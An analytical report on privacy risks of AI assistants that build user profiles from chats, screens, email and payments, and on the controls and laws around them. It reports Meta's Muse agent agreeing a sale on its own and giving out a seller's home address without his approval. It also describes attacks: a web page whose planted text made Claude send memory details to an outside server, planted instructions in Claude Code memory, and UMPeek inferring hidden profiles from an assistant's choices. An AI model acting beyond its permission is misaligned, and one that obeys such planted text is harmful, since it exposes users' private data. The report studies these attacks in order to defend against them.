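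The evidence for harm from persuasion is weaker than for the other harms. Lee cites a 2026 study by Islam in which language models framed persuasive messages differently depending on the demographic group they were addressing. This shows that models tailor their messages, but not that the tailored messages change more minds. A GUM is much more detailed than a demographic group, so tailoring from one could be more effective, or could just have more chances to be wrong. Shaikh and colleagues list persuasion, advertising and surveillance among the main risks of their own design.

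### Insight and help that people did not ask for

Many of the same people valued what the systems inferred. One participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study compared the inferences to a journal and said they revealed patterns that reading the chat logs had not. Another liked seeing what they usually worried about, and one said they could put up with being a little creeped out if it saved them time. Participants tended to be more comfortable with inferences they rated as useful (the correlation was 0.61), but usefulness may not be the cause, since useful inferences were also more likely to be accurate.

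For some people, an assistant that remembers removes a burden. Taheri and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults, and seven welcomed being remembered. One, who is blind, was about to pay for ChatGPT and did not want to keep reminding it that they couldn't see. Another found it easier to tell an assistant about their blindness than to tell a driver, because drivers had cancelled rides after learning of it. Participants also complained that assistants made too little use of the information they had. One assistant had advised a participant with muscular dystrophy, who uses a wheelchair, to get up and take a walk.

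Participants in the Gumbo trial rated a quarter of its suggestions as strong or excellent. About a fifth were on the right track but failed because Gumbo couldn't carry them out. One of the good suggestions was a paper outline, which Gumbo wrote after a participant started reading about a new theoretical framework. The participant normally makes such outlines but had not told Gumbo so. This participant had called Gumbo's understanding of them "kind of scary", but was one of two who wanted to keep using it after the study, with some changes to which propositions it displayed.

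These benefits make it harder to judge how freely people accept the risks. Shaikh and colleagues note that a GUM improves as it receives more data, so good suggestions encourage users to share more. Some participants stopped thinking about the system within days. One wondered at first whether to be careful about what they said, but stopped caring after a day. A five-day study of five people can't show whether they would have regretted this later, but consent given on the first day may not reflect what someone would choose after a month of screenshots they had forgotten about.

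### People who appear in someone else's traces

Users get something in return for the risks, but their friends, partners and flatmates appear in the same traces without having agreed to it. Researchers call this problem interdependent privacy, meaning that one person's privacy depends on what others do. *IDP-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a journalist who pasted WhatsApp messages containing other people's information into a chatbot for help drafting an article.

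Chatbot users often share information about other people. In the donated conversations that *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) examines, 12.8% of exchanges contained information about family or friends, slightly more than the 11.7% that contained health information. People may not protect others' details the way they protect their own. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) found that students sometimes treated sensitive information differently depending on whose it was.

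Passive observation can capture information about other people without the user choosing to paste it. If Ana's sister messages her that she is leaving her husband and can't pay the rent, a screen observer on Ana's laptop can record it. The GUM could then add to Ana's profile that her sister is separating and in financial trouble. If the sister was exaggerating after an argument, the claim misrepresents her, and she can't correct a profile she doesn't know exists. If the claim is true, an assistant could reveal it when Ana asks for help planning a family party.

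The GUM's privacy filter gives the sister little protection because it is based on Ana's expectations, not her sister's. In the email study, one participant flagged two propositions that mentioned exchanges with other people and named friends, who were not there to be asked. The participant called the mentions a little surprising, although they could see that the names came from their own inbox.

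One of the most admired suggestions in the Gumbo trial raises the same difficulty. A participant was moving across the country with a roommate, and Gumbo produced a plan that worked backwards from the move-in date and identified moving services. The participant was delighted that Gumbo had inferred who the roommate was, their budget and their destination, as well as that the move was a source of worry. The conversation with the roommate entered the profile even though about half of it was not in English.

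## Who else can read or alter the profile?

In the Gumbo trial, few people could have seen a participant's profile. Commercial profiles are more exposed. An assistant may disclose part of a profile while doing a task for the user, and a stranger may trick the assistant into revealing more or infer the profile's contents from how the assistant behaves. Advertisers, courts and a company's next owner may obtain the underlying records. Strangers can also add information to a profile.

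### An assistant that gave out an address

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's new AI agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. According to *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026), Muse agreed to a deal on its own and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse replied "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb was out and knew nothing about the sale.

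Robb had entered the address as the pickup point but says he never allowed Muse to share it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) adds that a standing message setting let Muse make the arrangement, and that Robb expected another approval step before anyone visited. Sellers normally give buyers an address, so neither the information nor the recipient was unusual, but Robb had not decided that this buyer could come at this time.

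The address was a single fact that Robb had typed in for this purpose. An agent using a GUM would have many more facts and guesses available when a buyer asked an ordinary question. If someone asked why Ana was selling her bicycle so cheaply, her agent might answer that she had lost her job. Goel and Gurevych's tests of agents suggest that such answers would not be rare.

An agent could ask for approval before giving personal information to anyone new. This would probably have prevented Robb's problem, though people who get many of these requests may start approving them without reading them. Giving the agent less information also helps. Veronica Rivera, who studies privacy at Georgia Tech, told Sataua that the risk depends on "which keys you hand over". Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto pointed out that an agent with access to a credit card can read every past transaction within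 seconds, and that withdrawing access later doesn't take that information back.

### A web page that collected memories

In July 2026 the software developer Ayush Paul showed that a web page could get personal information out of Claude's memory. In *The Memory Heist*, Paul (2026) explains that Claude condenses a user's recent conversations into a few paragraphs each day and includes them in every new conversation. It can also search the full history. Paul set up a page containing text aimed at AI assistants. When Claude read the page, it sent his server his name, his employer and his home town, which is a common answer to security questions. Nothing in the conversation showed that this had happened.

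Paul considers the memory system itself secure and blames the combination of memory with web browsing. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, calls the general problem the "lethal trifecta". An assistant is at risk if it holds private data, reads text that a stranger may have written and can send data out. Removing any one of these stops the attack, but each is useful.

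Anthropic already limited which web addresses Claude could open, but Paul had found a gap in that rule. The company said it had identified the problem internally and paid no reward. It closed the gap by restricting which links Claude's browsing tool may follow. A fixed rule like this protects better than training a model to be suspicious, because it works even when the text fools the model. But it blocks only one way for data to leave, and every new tool that can send data may create another.

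Paul ran the demonstration on his own account, so it shows that the attack was possible but is not evidence that criminals used it. The memory's design made the attack easier because a summary of the user's life was present even in a conversation about an unrelated website. A product could leave less to steal by loading only the memories a task needs.

### Programs and people on the same computer

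Computer History's memory files are unencrypted, so, as Constantin points out, any program running under the same macOS account could read them. So could anyone using the unlocked Mac. The files describe the user's day in sentences, ten minutes at a time, so they are easier to interpret than a copied browser history, where someone would have to work out which of thousands of pages mattered. The 48-hour limit doesn't protect these summaries because it applies only to the raw event files.

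Full-disk encryption protects the files on a stolen laptop that is switched off, but not while the user is logged in. Encrypting the memory files with a key that only the ChatGPT app can use would protect them better. On company accounts, an administrator has to enable Computer History and each employee then has to agree separately, so an employer can't switch it on without the employee knowing. But an employer that manages the Mac may still be able to open the files.

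Shaikh and colleagues describe the GUM's propositions as private, and other applications can change them only with the user's permission. The software keeps them in a Python variable whose name begins with an underscore. By convention, other programmers should leave such a variable alone, but Python doesn't enforce this. Shaikh and colleagues also want applications to query the GUM, and a query can be about anything. A mail program that looks up which project the user is working on could also look up their health, unless the user can limit permission by topic.

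### Working out a profile from an assistant's choices

Someone who cannot open any files may still learn what a profile contains from how the assistant behaves. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, tested this with a method called UMPeek. Their attacker is an outsider the assistant is supposed to deal with, such as a colleague or a service provider. The attacker can send ordinary requests and see the replies, but has no access to the user's account and is not allowed to ask about the profile.

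UMPeek infers facts about the user from choices the assistant makes when a request leaves them open. Suppose the attacker asks for a restaurant without mentioning diet, and the assistant recommends vegetarian places. The user may be vegetarian, but the restaurants may just be good. UMPeek repeats the request to see if the choice recurs, then changes the task, for example by asking the assistant to arrange catering. Vegetarian catering supports the guess, and a meat-heavy menu contradicts it. If the attacker had asked for meat, the menu would not be evidence either way. UMPeek keeps a claim only if the assistant's choices support it and none contradicts it.

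Li and colleagues ran the UMPeek attack on 16,323 test interactions with each of three memory systems, allowing up to 16 follow-up requests. UMPeek's F1 score was 0.619, and the best of seven earlier attacks scored 0.100. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of recovered claims that are correct with the share of stored claims recovered. Most of the earlier attacks try to extract stored text, and they could not reach any in this test.

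Most of UMPeek's success came from how it chose its follow-up requests. On a balanced subset of the tests, it scored 0.651, but only 0.281 when it sent about as many requests in a fixed order. The first reply alone gave a score of 0.003, so an assistant can look safe when testers examine its replies one at a time.

Li and colleagues also tested three commercial memory services, from Google, Amazon and Mem0. They gave each service invented conversation histories and chose 20 facts that it had definitely stored. With at most three requests per fact, UMPeek recovered half of the 60 facts, and half of its claims were right. Its average F1 was 0.500, compared with 0.180 for the best rival method, although their margins of error overlapped on Google's service. In one case, a request for lesser-known places in Iceland returned suggestions suited to photographers, which revealed the user's interest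 in travel photography.

These figures cover facts that the services had kept, so they can't show how much of a typical person's profile would leak. The users were invented, and the published examples concern tastes rather than illness or debt. But an assistant's choices could easily reveal money trouble. If Ana's assistant always picked the cheapest flat and asked to pay the deposit in instalments, the letting agent could guess she was short of money. The method recovers what the profile contains, whether or not it is true, so a false proposition about Ana's job could leak as well. It also requires less access than the method in Duan and colleagues' tool-call study, where a model read the assistant's requests to outside services.

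Li and colleagues tested three defences:

| Defence | What it does | Recovery compared with no defence | Task score, multiple choice | Task score, tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivacyChecker | Checks whether each reply is appropriate to disclose | About 65% | 0.664 | 0.118 |
| Theory-of-Mind defence | Considers how the requester could use each reply | About 90% | 0.682 | 0.390 |
| Stateful Counterfactual Exposure Control | Withholds choices that the profile has changed | About 38% | 0.482 | 0.356 |

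The 38% is calculated from the average scores that Li and colleagues report. Stateful Counterfactual Exposure Control compares each choice with the one the assistant would have made without the profile, and starts withholding choices once the differences add up to a set limit. It protected the profile best on average but lowered the multiple-choice score considerably. Some loss is hard to avoid because the choices that reveal a profile are often the ones that make a personalised assistant useful.

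### Advertisers, contractors and trackers

ChatGPT began showing adverts in the United States in February 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, dated 21 October, reports a total of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers. People on the Free and Go plans see the adverts, often below an answer.

For *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, Cox (2026) bought two adverts to see how the targeting works. An advertiser can describe the conversations in which an advert would be relevant, and Cox asked for people discussing privacy or current technology. An advertiser can also upload email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers, which OpenAI compares with its users' details. The advertiser needs at least 25,000 matched users to show adverts to the people on such a list, and can use a smaller list only to exclude people, which makes it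 hard to single out one person. OpenAI told Cox that it deletes the uploaded files, usually within 24 hours.

Reports differ on how far ChatGPT's adverts use older information. Teixeira (2026), in *ChatGPT começa a exibir anúncios e usa histórico para personalização*, a report from Brazil, describes adverts that use a person's history. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, describes adverts based on the current conversation and not on past chats or memories. The rules may differ between countries. Users can switch personalisation off, but adverts can still follow the current conversation, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT може таргетувати рекламу за номером телефону та email* (2026). Adverts therefore use past chats in some places, but the role of saved memories is less clear.

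OpenAI says it does not share personal data with advertisers, and Cox's investigation found no sign that advertisers can read chats. But they can still infer something from a click. If a lender aims an advert at conversations about missed rent and Ana clicks on it, the lender can guess what she was discussing. If she then fills in a form, the lender can attach her name to the guess. The guess may be wrong, because adverts are only loosely matched to conversations. Advertisers were also among the recipients that made Monteiro and colleagues' participants least comfortable.

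The company's contractors may see the text itself. Cox describes Project Lily, in which OpenAI's contractors read real users' prompts. Code on a chatbot's website can also send parts of a chat to outside companies. Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, reports a study by the Spanish research institute IMDEA in which rejecting cookies left 80.8% of third-party services active. A chat title such as "Paying rent after redundancy" reveals more about a user than most single web pages would.

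### Courts and new owners

In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in the copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers. In November 2025 the judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The users were not parties to the case. A protective order limits who may see the material. Removing names helps protect the users, but Ko and colleagues' agent still identified one person from 30 masked ChatGPT conversations.

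Anyone who holds a user's chats could build a profile from them without access to the existing one. Monteiro and colleagues built GUM-style profiles from exported ChatGPT histories. A court that obtains such records, or a company that buys them, could do the same, perhaps with a better model than the one the user knew about.

Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, is the clearest case of a sale. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) records that the court approved the bidding rules on 4 November. By then 39 states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions for the sale. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft contract included none of them.

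On 16 November, a company called Smirks and Pangs signed a $10 million purchase agreement with Character.AI. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the deal required a court order allowing the transfer of users' chats without asking them again, and that the seller's privacy promises would end at closing. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the bidder was one day old when Character.AI picked it.

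On 24 November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the plan. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* names 41 states and the District of Columbia. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarises the objection from the California attorney general's press release. The objection concerned more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and the attorneys general pointed out that the company had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information. Each chat was connected to a user's profile, and some users had confided in characters posing as therapists or doctors. The data also included risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it had flagged, so a buyer would receive the company's judgements about people as well as their words.

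Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's bankruptcy auction with a bid worth over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). User data will move to the new owner, but minors' accounts and data will not. This exclusion meets part of the attorneys general's objection, but adults' chats remain in the sale. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a venture fund owns the buyer and that a hearing on 7 and 8 December will decide whether the sale goes through.

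### Evidence from strangers

In the GUM study, a phishing email produced a fairly confident but false proposition about its recipient's interests, although the sender had no access to the GUM. The email got in even though participants had left out promotions and social updates when they exported their mail. The sender almost certainly wanted a password, so the false proposition was a side effect, but someone could also plant one on purpose.

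The GUM that Shaikh and colleagues built records which program, such as the screen observer, collected each observation, but not who wrote the words in it. The language model has to work out from the text which parts reflect the user. An email that mentions "your overdue loan" looks much the same whether it comes from Ana's bank or from a swindler. It may reach the model without Ana opening it, because the notification observer forwards the text of every alert.

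Repetition makes this worse. If the swindler writes every week, the search step will find the earlier proposition about Ana's debts, and the revision step may raise the system's confidence in it, as it did with the ice cream recipes. The privacy filter won't prevent this, because it estimates whether Ana would expect the system to record the information, not whether the information is true.

Text from strangers can also contain instructions meant for the model, as Paul's web page did. If such an instruction gets into memory, it can affect every later conversation. Researchers at Cisco altered the memory files of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and it then recommended insecure practices as good ones and gave no security warnings. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt, the standing instructions that carry the most weight with the model. Cisco's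 researchers say this significantly reduces the problem. Planted instructions then carry less weight, but planted facts can still mislead the assistant, because memory is useful only if the assistant uses the facts in it. Computer History's plain-text files may be open to similar tampering, because a program that can read a user's files can often change them too.

Keeping independent records limits the damage from distorted memories. In the *MemDoctor* tests, these memories caused far fewer wrong answers when something else in memory supported the right one. Ana's bank record could provide that support, because it would show no loan payments to the supposed lender.

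A GUM could also adapt UMPeek's rule for accepting claims. UMPeek drops a guess that a later choice contradicts, and accepts an indirect guess only after the same request or a different one produces a matching choice. In Li and colleagues' tests, this rule raised the share of correct claims from 55% to 63%, though they used it to attack profiles, not to protect them. A GUM would need a stricter version for incoming messages, because a scammer can easily send the same claim twice. The second piece of evidence should be something the user did, such as a reply or a payment. A click would be weak evidence, because phishing emails are designed to get clicks.

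## What control do users have, and how well does it work?

Ana could find and delete a planted claim about an overdue loan in her profile, but she would also have to remove its source, or the system might write the claim again. Controls that keep a trace from being collected or stored spare her this search, but she has to set them before she knows what the system would conclude.

### Before the system collects anything

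Computer History stays off until the user turns it on. According to OpenAI, users then choose which apps and websites to include, and the company advises them to pause collection for sensitive work. IT Brief Australia reports that the feature never logs private browsing. Ana could therefore open a private window to keep the page on redundancy rights out of the log, but she would have to think of it on the evening she is worrying about her salary.

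Google offers a similar choice for Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets its chatbot Gemini draw on a person's other Google services. Users can connect Photos, YouTube, Search services and Workspace separately. But one switch covers all of Workspace, including Gmail, Calendar and Drive, so someone who wants help with their calendar apparently has to share their email too. Before Gemini can use Photos, people must turn on face grouping, mark which face is theirs and let Google estimate where photos without a location were taken. Google did, however, disconnect Workspace and Photos for people who had linked them before the launch, so they had to choose again.

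Some collection begins without a specific choice by the user. In a privacy notice of 26 October 2026, Google says that in some regions it may import adults' calling or texting history into their Gemini activity when they upgrade to Gemini.

An exclusion list blocks a source, but most circumstances leave traces in several sources. If Ana excludes her bank's website from Computer History, the feature can still log the job sites, and Finances still receives her transactions through Plaid. She also has to guess in advance which sources will be revealing.

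People can also forget what they agreed to. Shaikh and colleagues report that two of the five participants in the Gumbo trial sometimes forgot that it was processing their activity until they went back to the list of propositions. A third was aware of it throughout. All five knew that the trial would end after five days, so forgetting is probably more common with a product that runs for years. An occasional reminder showing a few recent propositions might work better than an icon in the menu bar.

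Local processing would limit who receives the traces, which is partly why Shaikh and colleagues chose open models. But in their studies the models ran on servers that the research team controlled, so participants had to trust the researchers instead of a company. Running everything on the device would keep the traces from a provider's contractors, from courts that order the provider to hand over records, and from anyone who buys the provider. It would not make the inferences more accurate or stop other programs on the computer from reading the files.

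Even a local system may rely on outside services. Gumbo calls Google's Gemini when a suggestion requires a web search or running code. Users have to turn these tools on, but once they do, a search for cheap suit rentals in Chicago gives Google a hint about their plans and budget.

None of these settings helps against a company that builds a profile from activity in its own app without asking. Shaikh and colleagues suggest defending against this with software that generates fake activity to obscure real activity. This could hide a secret, but a system that treated the fake searches as real would also record false propositions about the user, some of which could be more damaging than the truth.

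### The GUM's privacy filter

A GUM runs each observation through a privacy filter before using it to write propositions. Shaikh and colleagues give the example of an imaginary computer science professor who types a bank password into a website. The system searches his GUM for related propositions and finds, among others, that he is careful with access credentials and discusses money only with his spouse. A language model uses these and the new observation to answer five questions based on contextual integrity.

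| What the model has to decide | Its answer for the password |
|---|---|
| Is the user disclosing anything new? | Yes |
| What type of data is it? | Bank credentials and account information |
| Whom are the data mainly about? | The professor |
| Who would receive the data? | An AI model (with a description of the GUM) |
| Should the model receive them? | No |

Because the last answer is no, the system drops the observation. It would let through a work email about a conference.

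The model's answers are all descriptions except the last, which is a verdict based on what the profile suggests this user would want. This lets the filter adapt to each person, unlike a fixed list of forbidden topics. But a new profile is empty, so the filter probably works worst in the first days.

The filter checks observations, but many sensitive conclusions come from observations that look harmless. A page about redundancy rights and two visits to job sites would probably all get through. In the published design, the system does not run the filter again on the proposition it then writes about Ana's job. A model also has to read the password to block it, so if that model runs on a server, the password has already left the computer.

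Participants in the email study flagged seven of the full GUM's 180 propositions (about 4%) as violating their privacy, and two people accounted for five of the seven. The study didn't test the GUM without the filter, so it can't show how many violations the filter prevented or how many harmless emails it discarded.

Shaikh and colleagues also showed participants three sets of answers to the contextual integrity questions, from the full GUM and its two cut-down versions. Eleven of the 18 preferred the full GUM's answers. Participants rated their preferred set 6.06 out of 7 for accuracy on average. However, the published example mostly lists what the first author had shared and with whom, such as an email address with the scheduling service Calendly. A system can get that list right and still make bad decisions about what to record.

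One Gumbo participant objected because the filter took their discussing a sensitive topic with others as permission to record it. Someone who tells a friend about an illness has not agreed to a lasting record of it. Nissenbaum's theory supports this objection, because a friend and software are different recipients, and different norms may apply to each. The filter does identify the recipient, but it takes its evidence from how the user behaves with other people.

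The same participant wanted to be able to audit the filter. This is hard because a full log of what the filter blocked would contain the information the user wanted to keep out. A log of only times and data types would be safer but less useful for finding mistakes.

Users could also state their own rules, as Shaikh and colleagues note. A rule such as "record nothing about my health" would be easy to apply to a doctor's letter but much harder to apply to a monthly pharmacy payment.

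### Rewriting a question before sending it

Before a user sends a message, Attribution Shield, the tool that Dash and colleagues built, predicts what memory ChatGPT would save from it. If that memory would be sensitive, the tool warns the user and suggests a less personal wording. For example, it would turn "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general request for quitting strategies.

The researchers used three open models and examples from only five users to predict the memories ChatGPT would save. Two of them then compared the predictions with the memories ChatGPT had saved. They judged 78% very similar when the model was trained on the examples, and 84% when it only saw some of them in its prompt. An outsider can therefore roughly reproduce ChatGPT's choice of what to save, which makes a warning feasible.

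Dash and colleagues report that over 94% of the rewritten queries prevent attribution to the user, but they tested only about 36 queries. GPT-4o compared each original query with its rewritten version and chose the one that revealed less about the user's own actions. The test shows that the new wording was more discreet, but not whether ChatGPT would still have saved a memory. It might have, because a request for ways to quit cannabis could lead to the same kind of guess about the user as the request for bands like Nirvana.

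Rewriting did little harm to the answers. Two researchers judged that 87% to 91% of the rewritten queries still got a useful response. The bigger drawback is the time it takes users. GPT-4o found something personal to rewrite in at least 12,784 of the 22,971 queries in the dataset, or 56%. The dataset includes only conversations in which ChatGPT had saved at least one memory, so the share in ordinary use is probably lower. Anyone who reviewed every suggestion would still be editing many of their messages.

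Users can't reword what a system learns by passive observation. Ana can rephrase a question about redundancy to reveal less, but she can't do the same with a missing payment. Monteiro and colleagues make the broader point that limiting what a system receives can't fully determine what it infers from the rest.

### Reading and correcting the profile

The idea that people should be able to inspect the models systems keep of them is much older than chatbots. Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, has worked since the 1990s on "scrutable" user models, which let people look up what the model contains about them and why.

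Gumbo's Memory page lists the propositions in its general user model (GUM), and users can edit them, delete them or add their own. Some participants disliked reading judgements about themselves, so Shaikh and colleagues ask whether such a system should show people the raw model, a softened version or nothing. Hiding a judgement may spare someone's feelings, but if the system keeps using it, the user can't correct it.

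OpenAI describes ChatGPT's memory summary as a high-level view that may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for the summary or drawn from sources it doesn't display individually. A detail left out as unsuitable could easily be the one a user most wants to check. ChatGPT may also list sources below an answer, such as a past chat or an email, but this list can be incomplete too. So a user who finds no mistakes in the summary can't be sure that ChatGPT has nothing wrong about them.

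Users can highlight a passage in the summary and type a correction. In Finances, they can ask ChatGPT to reclassify a transaction and remember the change. But OpenAI says ChatGPT can't change a credit report or file a dispute, so users have to contact Experian about errors. Until Experian corrects the report, the error could return with each monthly update.

Alongside its other sources, Gemini keeps a simpler list of information that users typed in or asked it to remember. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains how to view, edit and delete each entry. Because users chose what to save, they are unlikely to find an inference there that they didn't know about.

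An error in a user model can last a long time if nobody notices it. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, give the example of a person with a gluten allergy who asks an assistant to suggest a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. The assistant might conclude that the person is no longer allergic and use this in later recommendations. The law in some places gives people a right to correct such errors, but people have to find an error before they can use that right.

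There is little evidence on how many people use these controls. In the study by Dash and colleagues, only 25 of the 65 people with saved memories had ever asked ChatGPT in a message to save or change one. That count leaves out anyone who edited memories on the settings page, but asking in a message is probably the easiest control the product has.

Seeing a profile may also reassure people instead of prompting them to change it. Monteiro and colleagues cite earlier research in which looking at a privacy dashboard made people less concerned. In the Gumbo trial, several participants who had worried about privacy at first later offered the system more data.

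### Deleting a trace and deleting an inference

When a user deletes a trace, the system keeps any conclusions it drew from that trace unless its designers made it delete them too. If the user deletes only a conclusion, the system can draw it again from the trace. OpenAI's and Google's published rules show both problems.

| What the user does | What goes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a ChatGPT conversation | The conversation and the app data stored in it | Any separate saved memory made from it |
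| Deletes a saved memory | The memory, though logs may last 30 days | Mentions of the fact in past conversations |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" | What ChatGPT remembered from past chats, within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
| Disconnects a bank account from Finances | Synced data, within 30 days | Past conversations and financial memories |
| Deletes history in ChatGPT's browser | The visits and, after a refresh, the browser memories drawn from them | Conversations and ChatGPT's general memory |
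| Disconnects an app from Gemini | Gemini's access to the app | Facts that have entered past chats |

Suppose Ana wants to remove every sign of ChatGPT's guess that she has lost her job. She disconnects her bank account, and OpenAI and Plaid delete the synced data within 30 days. She also has to delete the conversation in which ChatGPT wrote "since you have lost your job". If ChatGPT made a financial memory or a general saved memory from that conversation, she has to delete those separately. Computer History may also have a file about that evening on her Mac. She has to find each copy herself, and missing one could bring the guess back.

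OpenAI told users in its launch announcement, *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), that they were "always in control" of their information. It lets users delete each copy of that information, but they have to know where the copies are.

Computer History's 48-hour limit does not cover its written summaries, so Ana has to remove those herself. She can delete individual items, clear the last ten minutes, hour or day, or clear the whole history.

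In ChatGPT's web browser, deleting data can also change the conclusions drawn from it. OpenAI says that after a user deletes browsing history, the browser refreshes its memories to leave out the deleted visits. The refresh does not affect ordinary conversations or ChatGPT's general memory. According to OpenAI, deleting all chats doesn't clear the browser memories.

A GUM could work in a similar way because it links each proposition to its observations. If Ana deleted the visits to the job sites, the system could find every proposition that relied on them and either delete it or rescore it using the remaining evidence. But a proposition based only on another proposition would remain, because the GUM doesn't link propositions to one another.

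Google tells users who want to remove a fact from Gemini to delete every chat containing it and disconnect the app it came from. If they do only one of these, Gemini may still find the fact in the other place. Removing a fact that came from one email can therefore mean disconnecting the whole inbox. Users can delete the email itself, but Google warns that Gemini may take days to reflect the change.

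Some controls hide information without deleting it. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a fact but leaves its source in place. According to OpenAI, archiving a chat keeps it in the account, along with any data from connected apps. If a user turns memory off and later turns it on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from the old chats. Hiding can still help someone who mainly wants a product to drop a painful subject, but a court, a hacker or a new owner could still get the stored data.

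When a user deletes Gemini activity, Google removes it from view first and from storage later, and the user can't check whether the stored copy is gone. Gemini activity expires after 18 months by default, and users can change this to three or 36 months. Even with activity saving turned off, Google keeps conversations for up to 72 hours. A court can also override a company's deletion rules, as one did with OpenAI in 2025.

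Loomba and Leong point out that an assistant's memory is usually kept in searchable storage, separate from the model's parameters, so a company can find and delete a particular entry. But if "Improve the model for everyone" is on, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to train its models, and deleting the entry later does not undo any training already done.

### Controls over single claims

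Most of these settings apply to a whole app, conversation or memory system. Monteiro and colleagues propose letting people control each inference separately, because an inference can be wrong, out of date, or fine in one context and harmful in another. They describe controls that apply when the system draws, stores or shares an inference.

The system would show the user each new inference with the evidence for it, and use the inference only if the user accepted it. Ana would see the guess about her job next to the missing salary and the two job sites, and could reject it if her pay was just late. Reviewing inferences this way would also address participants' complaint that the software turned material from a single task into a lasting fact about them.

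While the system keeps an inference, the user could do three things with it:

- **Correct or withdraw it**, if it is wrong. One participant wanted to be able to reply to an inference with "chat, you're wrong".
- **Restrict it**, if it is true but private. Ana might let ChatGPT use the fact that she is short of money for her budget but nowhere else.
- **Let it expire**, if it is tied to a task or a passing situation. "Ana is looking for a job" could lapse after a month unless new evidence supports it.

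The user would approve the recipient and the purpose before an inference goes to anyone else. Participants wanted this especially for tools that act on their behalf. When participants were asked to sketch their boundaries, one drew a private zone that nobody could enter, a zone of daily tasks that the platform could see but not use for personalisation, and a professional zone where personalisation was welcome.

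Wrong and unwelcome inferences need different remedies, because correction doesn't help when an inference is true but unwelcome. Monteiro and colleagues add that these controls could make an assistant more useful as well as more private, since an inference that misrepresents someone also leads to bad answers.

Restriction is hard to enforce because an assistant's choices can reveal a claim it never states, as in Li and colleagues' attack. To keep a letting agent from guessing that Ana is short of money, the assistant would have to stop using that claim when it chooses flats for her, which would make its suggestions worse.

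Approving every proposition would also take a lot of time. If a GUM wrote ten new propositions an hour during an eight-hour day, reviewing all 80 at ten seconds each would take about 13 minutes a day, or more than an hour in a working week. Ten an hour is probably a low estimate, because one observation can produce several propositions, and ten seconds is short for checking evidence. Most of these checks would be unnecessary, since participants were uncomfortable with no more than about a quarter of the inferences they rated, even though the selection leaned towards sensitive ones.

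Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that standing preferences take less effort than individual approvals but ignore the context of each claim. A system could restrict claims about relationships by default, since participants were most protective of these, and let users make exceptions. But reactions within each category varied so much that a complete ban would block many inferences people didn't mind.

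Another compromise is to ask the user only when the system is moderately confident, as Horvitz's LookOut did. The system could also consider possible harm, asking about Ana's job or health but not her taste in music. It would then depend on its own estimate of sensitivity, and Monteiro and colleagues warn that a sensitivity label can't resolve discomfort caused by surprise or weak evidence.

Nobody in the study used these controls. Participants could trace inferences back to their messages, and they said what else they wanted. People often ask for detailed settings and then don't change them, so a trial would have to measure how many inferences users still correct after several months and how many prompts they approve without reading.

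| Control | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in and pausing | Collection before the user agrees or during a pause | Traces from days when the user forgets the system is running |
| Excluded apps and sites | Traces from those sources | The same circumstance showing up elsewhere |
| Local processing | Copies on a company's servers | Wrong inferences, and other programs on the computer |
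| The GUM's privacy filter | Some sensitive observations before storage | Sensitive conclusions from harmless-looking observations |
| Rewriting queries | Personal details in typed questions | Payments, page visits and guesses based on the topic |
| Viewing and correcting | Errors the user notices | Claims the summary omits, and true claims the user wants to hide |
| Deleting a trace | New inferences from that trace | Conclusions the system has already stored |
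| Deleting an inference | Further use of that copy | Other copies, and the trace that could produce it again |
| Expiry | Claims that outlast the situation | Harm done before the date, and situations that last longer |
| Approving each recipient | Direct disclosure to people the user refuses | Hints in the assistant's choices, and approvals given without reading |

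## What does the law say about inferred facts?

A company can change or remove its settings, but it must respect its users' legal rights. The law is less settled on how far those rights cover conclusions a system has drawn than on how far they cover addresses or payments. Suppose Ana pauses her usual wine order, pays a chemist's and opens a page about maternity pay. A system that can read her card payments and browser records that she may be pregnant, with a confidence of 0.4.

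In the EU, the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The United States has no general equivalent, and much of the protection there comes from state laws such as the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA).

### Is the guess her personal data?

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The definition doesn't require the information to be true or to come from that person. A GUM closely fits the GDPR's separate definition of profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their health, economic situation or behaviour.

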